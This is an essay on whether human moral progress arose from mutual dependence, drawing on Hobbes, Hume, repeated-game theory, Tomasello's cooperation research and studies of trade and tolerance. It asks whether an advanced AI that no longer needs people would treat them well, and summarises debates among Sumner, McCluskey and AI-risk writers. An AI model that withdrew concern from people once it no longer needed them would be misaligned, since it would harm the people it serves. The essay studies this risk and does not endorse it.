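# Mutual dependence as a cause of moral progress, and whether advanced AI would feel the same pressure

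## The claim that people grew kinder because they needed each other

Moral progress is improvement in how people treat others or in whose interests they count. The end of legal slavery is the usual example, and the spread of the vote to workers and women is another. Historians and philosophers have attributed such changes to better arguments, wider sympathy, religious conviction and growing wealth. A less flattering explanation is mutual dependence. On this view, people extended rights and concern to one another because they needed one another as trading partners, workers, soldiers and allies, and because those they left out could retaliate.

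If mutual need made people kinder, an AI that needed nothing from people would not be under the same pressure. This weakens one argument for optimism about AI. Some people who expect AI systems to surpass humans in ability hope the systems will also surpass them in decency, since humans seem to have grown more decent as they grew more capable.

### A landlord and a tenant

Suppose a tenant pays £1,000 a month for a flat, and the boiler breaks. A repair costs £600. If she moves out, the landlord expects the flat to stand empty for two months, which would lose him £2,000. Dependence is how much one party would lose if the other stopped contributing, so his dependence on her is £2,000. Her outside option, meaning what she can get without his agreement, is a similar flat down the road at £1,050. Because she would lose little by moving there, she has leverage, which is the power to make another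 party worse off by withholding something it needs or by imposing a burden on it. She would be using the second kind of leverage if she took him to court. He repairs the boiler because the repair costs less than he would lose if she left.

None of this requires the landlord to like his tenant. Caring about others means giving weight to their welfare for its own sake, whatever they can offer or threaten. A landlord who cared about his tenant would mend the boiler because she was cold. The moral circle of a person or society is the set of beings whose interests they count in this way.

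Moral progress is hard to study because a landlord who cares about his tenants and one who only wants to keep the rent coming in can both mend the boiler. They act differently only when the housing market changes. If ten applicants are waiting for the flat, so that it would stand empty for a day at most, the calculating landlord stops mending boilers unless the law makes him, while the caring one carries on. Historians mostly see what people did and have to infer their motives.

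### From Hobbes to Harari

The part of this claim about hitting back comes from Thomas Hobbes. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. This equality at first makes them enemies, because two people who want the same thing each have some hope of getting it, and each is safest striking first. Hobbes thought that fear of death, desire for the things that make life comfortable, and hope of getting them by work incline people to peace, and that a power strong enough to keep everyone in awe then makes the peace hold.

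A being that had no reason to fear people and no use for what they produce would lack these motives for peace. But it would also lack one of Hobbes's motives for attack, the desire for safety. He thought that people who attack for safety need to continue only until they see no other power great enough to endanger them. The being would still have the motive he called competition, which arises when two parties want the same thing and cannot both have it.

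A century later, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume changed one feature of human life at a time and asked whether rules of justice and property would still be useful. He argued that they would be useless if everything were unlimited, if people loved everyone as they love themselves, or in a starving city under siege. He then imagined creatures living among us who can reason but are too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. Hume concluded that we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity but no justice, and that they could hold no property against us, so only our compassion and kindness would protect them.

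Hume thought animals were plainly in this situation. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to see Native Americans the same way, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He thought women in many nations lived in something like slavery, but could commonly break up men's alliance against them through charm and social skill. He also gave an account of progress, in which rules of justice start in the family, extend to a society of several families, and extend again when separate societies deal with each other for mutual advantage, in proportion to "the force of their mutual connexions".

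Readers still disagree about the passage on the weak creatures. Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, takes Hume to restrict true society to rough equals, so the creatures neither help to make the conventions of justice nor benefit from them, although they can obey and can resent it. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, names rough equality of power as one of Hume's conditions for justice and calls the paragraph controversial. Most important here, Hume distinguishes the protection of justice, which requires rough equality, from that of humanity, which does not. He therefore does not support the view that people are kind only to those they need. His American example is less comforting, because humanity failed there along with justice.

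In the late nineteenth century, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim based the idea on work rather than power. Leighton Woodhouse summarizes the theory in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, an essay on AI and democracy. Among self-sufficient farming households, a storm could kill a quarter of the population without changing the social structure much, and religion has to hold people together because work does not. With a complex division of labour, everyone depends materially on everyone else, so each person is worth more to the whole and individual rights come to seem almost sacred. Woodhouse gives the example of air travel, which a few thousand absent airport security staff can throw into chaos. One absent guard changes nothing, however, because society depends on the guards as a group, so they have leverage only if they act together.

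Woodhouse concludes that how far a state responds to its people depends on the material balance of power between them, and expects people to lose their rights when their labour is no longer needed. Durkheim put more weight on solidarity, the moral tie that he thought forms between people who do different work for one another. That tie might last after the need for their work ends, even though their leverage would disappear immediately.

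The best-known recent version comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called the nineteenth and twentieth centuries the ages of the masses in a talk on his book *Homo Deus* (Harari, 2017). Almost all advanced countries, including dictatorships, spent heavily on schools, hospitals, vaccination and sewers in that period. Harari argues that they did so because rulers needed millions of fit and educated soldiers and workers. In *The Post-Human World*, an interview with Harari, Thompson (2017) gives the example of free health care in late nineteenth-century France, Germany and Japan, where governments wanted stronger armies and not simply happier citizens.

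In *Homo Deus*, excerpted by Eliason, Harari extends the point from welfare to rights. He reports the argument that political rights are good because the soldiers and workers of democracies perform better than those of dictatorships. He adds that a similar rationale favoured votes for women after the First World War, when governments had seen how much industrial war relied on women. He then asks whether the moral argument will be enough to protect rights once the masses lose their economic importance. Harold James (2023), another historian, similarly argues that the mass armies that followed the French Revolution democratised both the military and politics, and that war fought through technology is now moving power away from the people.

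Harari fears what he calls a useless class. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an extract from the book, describes people who contribute nothing to "the prosperity, power and glory of society". In the talk, he inferred that such people would have no political power either.

His examples of dictators fit the larger thesis awkwardly. Hitler and Stalin needed the masses about as much as any elected government did, and they gave them clinics and schools but not political freedom. Need gave these rulers a reason to keep people healthy and trained, but that leaves open whether it also gives rulers a reason to free people or care about them.

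### The argument about AI

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Those with power widened their concern mainly because they needed the people they had left out, or because those people could make exclusion costly.
2. This pressure works only where there is need and rough parity, so that the stronger party can neither do without the weaker nor override it at will.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI would have neither relation to people. It could get what it wanted without them, and they could not hurt it.
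4. So the pressure that improved human conduct would not act on such an AI.
5. So human moral progress is no reason to expect that such an AI would treat people well.

The conclusion removes one reason to hope that advanced AI would treat people well, but it does not imply that AI would be cruel. Someone could accept all five steps and still expect good treatment because developers had trained the AI to care about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, doubt that training will produce anything like human kindness.

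The argument depends mostly on the word "mainly" in step 1. If need caused nine tenths of moral progress and moral argument caused the rest, human history still gives some reason for hope, provided an AI would be open to moral argument. The theory of repeated games supports step 2, since parties who expect to meet again can both gain by treating each other decently. Step 3 is about a future system, since present ones depend on people for chips, electricity and money.

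### Sumner and McCluskey on whether smarter agents behave better

The macroeconomist Scott Sumner holds the opposite view. He thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue beyond the human level. He defended this view at LessOnline, a 2025 gathering of bloggers and their readers, first in a conversation with Soares and then in a debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira (2025) released as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?*

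Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, sets out the argument that someone smarter should be better at reasoning and learning in general, including about morality. Dung's example, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The example fits the dependence thesis about as well, because leading scientists worked in an international community and relied on its many Jewish members.

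Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, replied in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025) by splitting Sumner's claim in two. The first part is that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, with an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. McCluskey gives that a probability above 90%. The second part is that these entities will cooperate with humans, and he finds the trends on that less reassuring. The first part could be true without the second, just as a town's landlords can deal honestly with one another for generations while neglecting their tenants' repairs.

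McCluskey has several reasons for doubting that an advanced AI's moral circle will include humans. People can measure economic progress by national income or life expectancy, but they judge the growth of the moral circle by their own current standards, so a series of passing fashions would also look like progress. He suspects that most of the growth came from weighing practical advantages and disadvantages, with a modest contribution from principled altruism. He uses chickens as a test case, since most people seem aware of the ethical objections to factory farming, but what they do about it seems to depend on the cost. His impression is that rising wealth has slightly improved the treatment of animals and that rising human intelligence has not. If this is right, a very rich AI might have to give up little to treat humans decently, but it would still need some reason to give up even that.

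After Sumner debated Shapira, McCluskey discussed Sumner's fuller position in *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025). Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who, as McCluskey understands him, held that moral claims can be true only in a sense that depends on society and history. Sumner also thinks an unaligned AI, one whose goals do not match its makers', would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. In Sumner's example, an AI that Nazis built but failed to align would empathise with Jews more than an AI aligned with Nazi values would. McCluskey thinks this is partly right, but says it likely depends on Nazi morality containing contradictions.

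In the same post, McCluskey argues that people protect animals that can do little for them partly to signal to other humans that they are cooperative. Dogs benefit more from this than octopuses because dogs can show gratitude and because other people easily notice how someone treats a dog. He thinks such signals grew more important as people left small towns and dealt more with strangers. This extends the idea of dependence to a third party, since the dog benefits from its owner's need for the neighbours. He sees no obvious force that would lead superintelligences to use such signals.

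McCluskey also tests Sumner's view against the case of psychopaths. If understanding others brought concern for them, psychopaths would have to be incapable of empathy, but McCluskey says they can empathise and typically do so only when it serves their goals. His source is a summary of expert opinion by Perplexity, an AI search tool, which is weak support for an important point. Overall, he thinks uncertainty about moral circles should keep a sensible person's probability of AI catastrophe below 90%, but that lowering it to 50% requires examining which goals developers are likely to train into AIs.

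### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that people grew kinder because they needed each other can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

- *Need is sufficient for concern.* Wherever one group depends on another, it comes to care about that group. A people whom others needed badly and treated brutally would count against this. The tenant shows how that can happen: if the law tied her to the flat, the landlord would depend on her rent as before and could leave the boiler broken. The claim bears on the years in which AI systems still rely on people.
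- *Need is necessary for concern.* Nobody extends concern to those who can offer nothing and threaten nothing. Counterexamples would be cases where people protected the powerless at real cost, and were not doing it to impress someone else. The argument about AI depends on something close to this claim. If need were merely sufficient, so that concern could just as well come from elsewhere, nothing would follow about an AI that had no needs.
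- *Concern lasts only as long as need.* A landlord who began by calculating may grow fond of his tenant and go on mending the boiler after the queue forms. Societies may do something similar through law and habit, in which case need could be necessary to start concern and unnecessary to keep it going. The test is what happened to groups that others once needed and then stopped needing. An AI that began by relying on people for its hardware and electricity, and later managed without them, would put people in that position.

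## How repeated dealings make decent treatment pay

Two neighbouring farmers, Ruth and Adam, need extra hands at harvest. If each helps the other, both do well. Each would do better still by taking help and giving none, and each does worst by helping and getting nothing back. Suppose they must decide before either knows what the other will do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they give its four payoffs standard letters:

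- T, the temptation, is what a farmer gets by taking help and giving none (5 in this example).
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both help (3).
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when neither helps (1).
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a farmer gets by helping and receiving nothing (0).

With only one harvest ahead, Ruth does better by staying at home whatever Adam does. If he helps her, she gets 5 instead of 3, and if he doesn't, she gets 1 instead of 0. Adam can reason the same way, so if both care only about their own harvests, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

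### The threshold for cooperation

Adam can punish cheating by refusing to help with future harvests. He can use the grim trigger strategy, which Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines. He helps in the first season and keeps helping as long as both have always helped, but after a single betrayal he never helps again.

Ruth then has to compare two streams of payoffs. To add them up, she needs a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next season is worth to her compared with the same payoff now. Her δ may be low because she is impatient, or because the arrangement may well end before next season. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses δ only for the chance of another round, which makes the average number of rounds 1/(1 − δ).

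If Ruth always helps, she gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If she cheats now, she gets T once and P in every later season, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Setting the first total at least equal to the second, multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation to hold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount Ruth loses in each later season if she cheats. S does not appear because she is not the sucker in either stream.

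With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. When δ is 0.9, helping is worth 30 to Ruth and cheating is worth 14. When δ is 0.2, helping is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25. The textbook chapter *Supergames* does the same calculation for two firms tempted to undercut each other's prices, with payoffs of 25, 15 and 5, and the threshold is again 0.5.

People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as this predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with ones in which chance decided after each round whether there would be another. The prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism by about as much as theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that where conditions fell short of the threshold, cooperation declined as players gained experience and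 settled at a low level. Their 2018 survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation was more likely above the threshold, but that meeting it did not guarantee that most people would cooperate.

### When one side can manage alone

Now suppose Ruth buys a machine that lets her harvest her crop alone for a payoff of 3, the same as she got from the partnership. A season of Adam's free labour would still be worth 5 to her. Her P is now 3, so her threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1, and anyone who discounts the future at all has a δ below 1. Cheating leaves her 2 better off in the first season and no worse off in later ones, because she loses nothing if Adam carries out his threat to stop helping for ever.

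Her threshold rises slowly at first and then steeply.

| Ruth's payoff alone (P) | Lowest δ at which she cooperates | Average number of seasons this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | no finite number |

When Ruth can get five sixths of the partnership's value on her own, an expected five seasons together are still enough to keep her honest. If she can get slightly more on her own, it takes 21 expected seasons, and if she can get slightly more than that, no number of seasons is enough. Her treatment of Adam might therefore show no change for years while her independence grew.

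Adam can still try to save the partnership by offering to do more of the work. If this raises Ruth's R to 4 and lowers his own to 2, her threshold drops back to 0.5, while his rises to 0.75 because he now gains less from continuing. The partnership can survive on these worse terms, and how much worse they can get is a question for bargaining theory. But he can make this offer only because his labour is still worth something to her.

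### A stake in the other's welfare

Ruth may also have a reason to look after Adam that does not depend on his threats. The biologist Gilbert Roberts set it out in *Cooperation through interdependence* (2005), and Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, restate his rule. Helping pays when

s × b > c

In this rule, b is the benefit to the recipient, c is what the helper gives up, and s is the helper's stake, meaning how much the helper gains for each unit the recipient gains. The rule generalises Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives, by replacing genetic relatedness with the stake.

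Suppose Adam breaks his leg in spring. Caring for him until summer would leave Ruth worse off by 2 and Adam better off by 10. If her stake in him is 0.5, his gain is worth 5 to her, so she helps. At 0.2 she breaks even, and at 0.1 she leaves him to manage. At zero, she gains nothing from helping him, so she would not give up even five minutes to save his life. The stake can also be negative, as it may be between competitors, and then she gains from his misfortune.

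Unlike reciprocity, a stake in another's welfare gives a reason to help even when no one would notice the help or could punish its absence. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the example of a tree that shades animals. They gain by protecting the tree, although it cannot thank them or retaliate. By the same logic, Hume's creatures, too weak to make anyone feel their resentment, would get some protection if they were useful.

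The protection that repeated dealings give a partner is narrow, though. Barclay reports experiments, run with a colleague, Pleasant, in which people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could pay to help their partner anonymously. They were more willing to pay when this kept a cooperative partner in the game than when it only raised the partner's earnings. They cared much less about how well the partner did than about having the partner there. The dictators Harari describes, who gave the masses clinics and schools but no political freedom, acted much as we would expect of people with this kind of stake in others.

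A stake also shrinks when the partner is easy to replace. In Barclay's model, help that nobody sees is worth giving when

(1 − f) × g × Δw/(1 − w) > a

where a is the cost of the help and g is the helper's net gain from each round of cooperation. The chance that the partnership lasts another round is w, the amount by which the help raises that chance is Δw, and f is the chance of finding an equally good replacement if the partner drops out. Suppose g is 2, w is 0.9, and the help would remove the remaining risk, so that Δw is 0.1. If Adam is irreplaceable, Ruth should pay up to 2 to save him. With an even chance of replacing him she should pay up to 1, and if she is certain to find someone as good she should pay nothing. Pleasant and Barclay's participants were likewise less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available.

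The easier it is to change partners, the more people usually help when others can see them, as long as onlookers hold a refusal against the person who refuses. That person may need one of the onlookers as a partner next. Barclay warns that this can produce superficial cooperation, in which people help while others are watching but switch partners when the old one is in real trouble.

### From useful help to felt concern

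All of this could be true of people who felt nothing for each other. But Barclay and colleagues expect people to feel more warmth towards those their fortunes depend on, though the link is imperfect. One explanation of how this tendency arose starts with food.

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues argue in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012) that early humans came to depend on foraging together, perhaps first by scavenging large carcasses and later by hunting. People who could not eat without partners had a direct interest in keeping possible partners alive, so natural selection favoured those inclined to help them, even when they were not foraging. In the paper's deliberately fanciful example, if another person's survival would bring me 1.3 extra offspring, I gain by giving up 1.2 to save them.

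Tomasello and colleagues model this life as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag is worth more and takes two hunters to catch. When both hunters are essential, neither gains by slacking, because then neither eats stag. They also give the example of two thieves who can feed themselves only by working together, one picking locks and the other cracking safes. Neither gains by betraying the other to the police, since the one who went free would starve. People who depend on each other this much aren't tempted to cheat, so no one has to deter them.

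Much of the evidence comes from experiments that compare young children with chimpanzees. In one, a pair of chimpanzees could reach a platform of food only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles, but when it was in one pile, the dominant animal often took everything, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Three-year-old children worked together readily on a similar task with either arrangement. In another experiment, three-year-olds shared rewards more equally when they had earned them together than when they had worked separately side by side or not worked at all. Chimpanzees rarely let a partner take food, whether or not they had worked together to get it.

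Chimpanzees recognise when they need a partner. When one could pull in a board of food alone, it did so, but when the job took two, it waited for a partner or even opened a door to let one in. Dependence produced this helpful behaviour with no sign of care. Human infants as young as 14 months fetch things and open doors for adults who offer them nothing in return. Chimpanzees sometimes help others too, but they help another get food only if they cannot get it themselves.

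The experiments are good evidence that people and chimpanzees differ in this way from early childhood, before children start enforcing social norms, but they do not show that foraging caused the difference. Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative, since modern hunter-gatherers may be poor guides to ancient ones and the fossil record provides little conclusive evidence.

The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that children show this eagerness for company long before they can forage. She preferred Sarah Hrdy's explanation. Human mothers relied on helpers and had their next baby before the last could feed itself, so infants survived by winning the attention and care of their mothers and others, and selection favoured that skill. Tomasello and colleagues replied that a trait useful to adults can begin to develop in childhood, and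 that shared childcare would not explain the skills people need to plan and coordinate a hunt. Hrdy's explanation also starts from need, but partly from the need of infants, who had little to give in return.

Two other commentators questioned the stag hunt. Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, noted that a chimpanzee gives up little by joining a monkey hunt, because the fruit it was eating will still be there afterwards. Tomasello and colleagues answered that the animal still risks its energy, time and safety. The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepted the core of the hypothesis but thought cheating was a bigger problem than they allowed, because even when a team needs every member, each would rather not be the one closest to a leopard.

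The second of the paper's two steps came when groups grew. Each member was less necessary to the rest and reputations were harder to track, so free riding spread. Groups also competed with one another, which made each group a single cooperative venture. People developed shared norms, felt guilt when they broke them, and helped strangers in their own group. This widened concern a good deal, but partly because of competition with rival groups, and it gave people no reason to care about the members of those groups.

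### Why a calculating partner might lose out

Reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile without making it fair. If a farmer has only one possible partner, he may accept very bad terms because a bad deal is still better than none. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that a power struggle then decides who gets what, and that fairness requires people to be able to choose their partners. If two farmers could each do equally well with other people, neither will accept less than those others would offer. Rewards then come to match contributions, so someone who puts in three times as much gets three times as much back. Their historical examples include medieval European traders and Jewish jewellers in New York, who exchanged valuable goods without binding institutions because a cheat risked losing future business.

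This explains fair behaviour but not yet moral feeling. To explain the feeling, Baumard and colleagues ask readers to choose between two partners who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when it suits him, while Ann does so because she thinks it is right. Ann is the safer choice, since she is less likely to cheat when a good opportunity comes along. Bob can seem as trustworthy as Ann only as long as he never misjudges who might find out about his cheating, and he can lose his reputation with a whole community through one mistake.

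People also look for signs of calculation. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought best of an administrator who quickly chose the boy, and thought less of one who hesitated for a long time, even if he also chose the boy. If calculation is this hard to hide, the most efficient way to get a reputation for being moral may be to be moral. Baumard and colleagues therefore suggest that people first dealt fairly out of self-interest, and that competition for partners then selected for a genuine concern with fairness.

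Guala (2013) objects in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms* that this account fits small foraging societies and large modern democracies but not the long unequal period between them. He thinks bargaining power explains all three. If he is right, a group that loses its bargaining power should expect moral norms to become less favorable to it. Warneken points out in *From partner choice to equity* that people often put need ahead of merit and give more to those who contributed less, which a theory about rewarding useful partners does not obviously predict. Roberts (2013) argues in *Competitive morality* that people compete to look like desirable partners. If so, one possible answer to Warneken is that people are generous to the needy to impress everyone else.

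### Where the pressure gives out

Reciprocity, stakes and partner choice each fail in different circumstances, and four of these matter most for the question about AI.

- Both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final season, so both cheat in it. That leaves no reason to behave well in the season before, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. As Hamilton College's *Game Theory* explains, strategies like Adam's can work because there is no fixed final period. A stake in future cooperation also runs out in the last season. A reputation with other people may still be worth protecting.
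- The partner is replaceable. Ruth loses little if Adam leaves, and little if he dies. She may still treat him well in public, for the benefit of whoever might replace him.
- The partner cannot retaliate. If someone forces Adam to keep working, Ruth gets 5 every season and not just once, and no value of δ makes it worth her while to help him. She still has a stake in keeping him fit for work.
- One side is self-sufficient. Ruth no longer fears losing Adam's help, her stake in him falls towards zero, and she has no reason to want him or anyone else to choose her. Of the four conditions, only this one disables all three mechanisms. It is also the condition that the argument about AI assumes. Her one remaining selfish reason to be kind would be that she needed some third party who minded how she treated him.

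These failures apply to people who act only for their own gain. Ann would go on helping in the last round. Baumard and colleagues report that in anonymous experiments most people commonly respect others' interests even when they gain nothing by it, which suggests that many people are like Ann. But such behaviour has more than one explanation. Tomasello and colleagues describe a rival theory, the Big Mistake Hypothesis. It holds that human altruism evolved in small groups of relatives and acquaintances, where kindness usually benefited the person who showed it, and that it now operates among strangers as if those conditions still held.

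On either explanation, kindness can outlast the advantage that produced it. People do not stop loving a friend as soon as the friend stops being useful, because they evolved to feel affection rather than to calculate the friend's usefulness. Selection might wear that affection away, but only over many generations. An agent that only calculated its own advantage could change its behaviour as soon as the result changed.

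## Trade and skilled work as sources of tolerance and fairness

A merchant ship arrives at a coastal town with a cargo worth 100. The ruler can seize the cargo, or he can let the merchants trade, which would bring the town 15 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, this yearly income is worth 15/(1 − 0.9), or 150. Seizing the cargo brings in 100 once, and the merchants never return. So the ruler leaves them in peace, even if he despises their religion.

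Small changes could make robbing the foreign merchants the better choice for the ruler. If local sailors could make the same voyage and bring the town 10 a year, the foreigners would add only 5 a year, worth 50 in all, and he would gain more by robbing them. The same would be true if the merchants drove such hard bargains that the town gained only 5 a year from them. In a famine the ruler may care less about later years, and at a discount factor of 0.8 even a gain of 15 a year is worth only 75.

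Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce cures destructive prejudices, and Hume and Adam Smith also linked it to virtue. Marx and Rousseau thought the opposite. Henrich's *Do markets make us fair, trusting, and cooperative* concludes from experiments that both sides are partly right. Commerce could improve how people treat each other by making peace profitable. It could also change people, so that those used to dealing fairly with strangers do so even when they have nothing to gain, and only this second effect would protect people whom nobody needs.

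### Sharing money with strangers

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) looked for such a change in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. In the study, 2,148 people played games with real money, with a day's local wage to divide. They played each game once, without knowing who their partners were.

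- In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to take whatever is left for them.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything.
- In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can give up a fifth of their own money to make an unfair divider lose three times that amount.

The team measured a community's involvement in markets by the share of calories its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This was zero for the Hadza and 100% in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% of the money. Across the three games, each extra 20 percentage points of market involvement was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 points higher, after controlling for income, wealth, education, community size and other differences. Market involvement accounted for 52% of the variation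 in average dictator offers between populations. The Au of Papua New Guinea bought only about 1% of their calories but still made fairly high offers.

The dictator game is the most informative of the three because the other player can't refuse or retaliate, and the divider will never knowingly meet them. In the other two games, fear of punishment might explain a generous offer, but the link between markets and generosity stayed the same when the team accounted for how readily each population punished low offers. So people in market societies seem to have adopted fairness as a motive of their own.

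These results are a problem for the Big Mistake Hypothesis, which attributes kindness to strangers to habits that evolved in small groups. If that were the whole explanation, people who live in small groups should be at least as fair to strangers as anyone else, but they were less fair. Henrich and colleagues think some communities developed norms for dealing with strangers, and these norms spread because they made exchange easier. If fairness to strangers depends on such norms, it could fade much faster than an evolved habit would.

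The study compared populations that already differed in their exposure to markets, so it can't show that markets made people fairer. People who followed Christianity or Islam also tended to make higher offers in some of the games, although that link disappeared when the team controlled for differences between continents. And giving up half a day's wage is a small sacrifice compared with freeing a slave or sharing political power.

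### Folktales and Greenland villages

In *Market exposure and human morality*, the economist Enke (2023) looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He used a catalogue of which of 2,564 story motifs each society told, and a database of the concepts in those motifs. He scored each society on how many of 30 market concepts, such as trade, money and profit, its stories contained, and compared this score with the stories' moral vocabulary. To measure universal values, he set words like "justice", "fairness" and "tolerance" against words like "family", "homeland" and "obedience".

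A society one standard deviation higher on the market score was about 0.40 standard deviations higher on universal values, 0.41 on trust, 0.44 on moral emotions such as guilt and shame, and 0.29 on helpfulness as opposed to selfishness. The pattern held between neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Modernisation in general does not seem to explain it, because societies whose stories mentioned education more had values that were less universal.

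Enke tested whether markets came first by using two features of geography that encouraged trade: nearness to old trade routes and variety in local environments. The differences in trade that these features predicted were also associated with differences in morality. But the estimates for universal values were three to four times as large as in the simple comparison, which may mean that geography affected morals in other ways too. Preachers also travelled along trade routes, and Enke's measure of those routes comes from research on how trade spread Islam. He got similar results using local environments alone, which are less open to this objection.

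Word counts are also a crude guide to values. Enke acknowledges that the word "fairness" counts the same whether a story mocks fairness or praises it. His score for universal values is also relative, so it rises if a society's stories mention family less often, even if they don't mention justice more often.

Comparing people in the same village avoids some of these problems. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) describe experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some people take part in the market economy and others live mainly from traditional subsistence. Participants could gain by breaking a rule. Those in the market economy behaved more morally towards anonymous people. They also treated fellow villagers and outsiders much alike, while people outside the market economy treated fellow villagers better than outsiders.

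*The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the study, overstates the finding in its title. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco found an association that differences in wealth, childhood, kinship and religion did not explain. But nobody assigned the villagers to their work, and people already comfortable with strangers may be more likely to take jobs among them.

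Although the three studies measure different things, they all found that people in markets distinguish less between insiders and strangers. This is a real widening of fairness, but the strangers are the kind of people one might trade with. None of the studies examined how people treat someone who could never be a customer, supplier or colleague.

### Hindus and Muslims in India's medieval ports

Trade has often failed to protect traders. Mobs have attacked Chinese traders in Indonesia, South Asian traders in East Africa and Jewish traders in Europe. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) asked what was different about South Asia's medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims lived together in relative peace for centuries.

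His model has locals, who have little reason to move, and outsiders, who can leave more easily because they have connections elsewhere. If the two groups sell the same things, a strong local who attacks an outsider can take his property and drive away a competitor. Local competitors are worse targets because they have nowhere else to go and would stay. If the groups supply things that make each other's goods more valuable, driving the outsiders away leaves the locals poorer. Jha uses this model to derive conditions for a lasting peace, and Muslim traders in the Indian Ocean met all of them.

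- *The groups' services complement each other.* Hindus produced goods such as textiles, and Muslims shipped them to the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the largest textile market in the world, and only Muslims could enter it.
- *Neither side can seize or copy what the other supplies.* A mob can take a warehouse but not a network of contacts across an ocean. Hindu traders could copy an overland route by dividing it into short stages, but most sea routes can't be divided in this way.
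- *Both sides share the gains.* Any Muslim could join the trade by following the pilgrims, including a recent convert. Competition between Muslim traders kept their prices down, so more of the profit went to the Hindus they dealt with.

In *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, Jha's interviewer for the podcast Rocking Our Priors also lists the weaker group's ability to stop work or leave as a condition. Without it, the stronger group can mistreat them and keep their services. An AI able to copy everything people supply would break Jha's second condition. It might still have some reason to trade with people because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

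People at the time could see the connection between trade and tolerance. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed many of its inhabitants. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple gave a large piece of temple land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the neighbouring port. A Muslim cleric writing in 1528 found it remarkable that Hindu chiefs on the south-west coast avoided oppressing Muslims, who were less than a tenth of the population. He attributed the growth of the ports to Muslim trade.

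European competition ended Muslim dominance of the ocean trade by the early eighteenth century. Jha counted riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, well after the original reason for tolerance had disappeared.

| 1850–1950 | Medieval ports | Towns with natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | All towns that were not medieval ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 53 | 476 |
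| Average number of riots | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Towns with at least one riot | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| Average deaths per town | 0.14 | 89 | 23 |

Being on the coast may explain part of the difference in how many towns had riots, since few of the other harbour towns had a riot. But among towns with similar geography, Jha still found that the medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as other towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have any. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, and researchers usually associate both with more violence.

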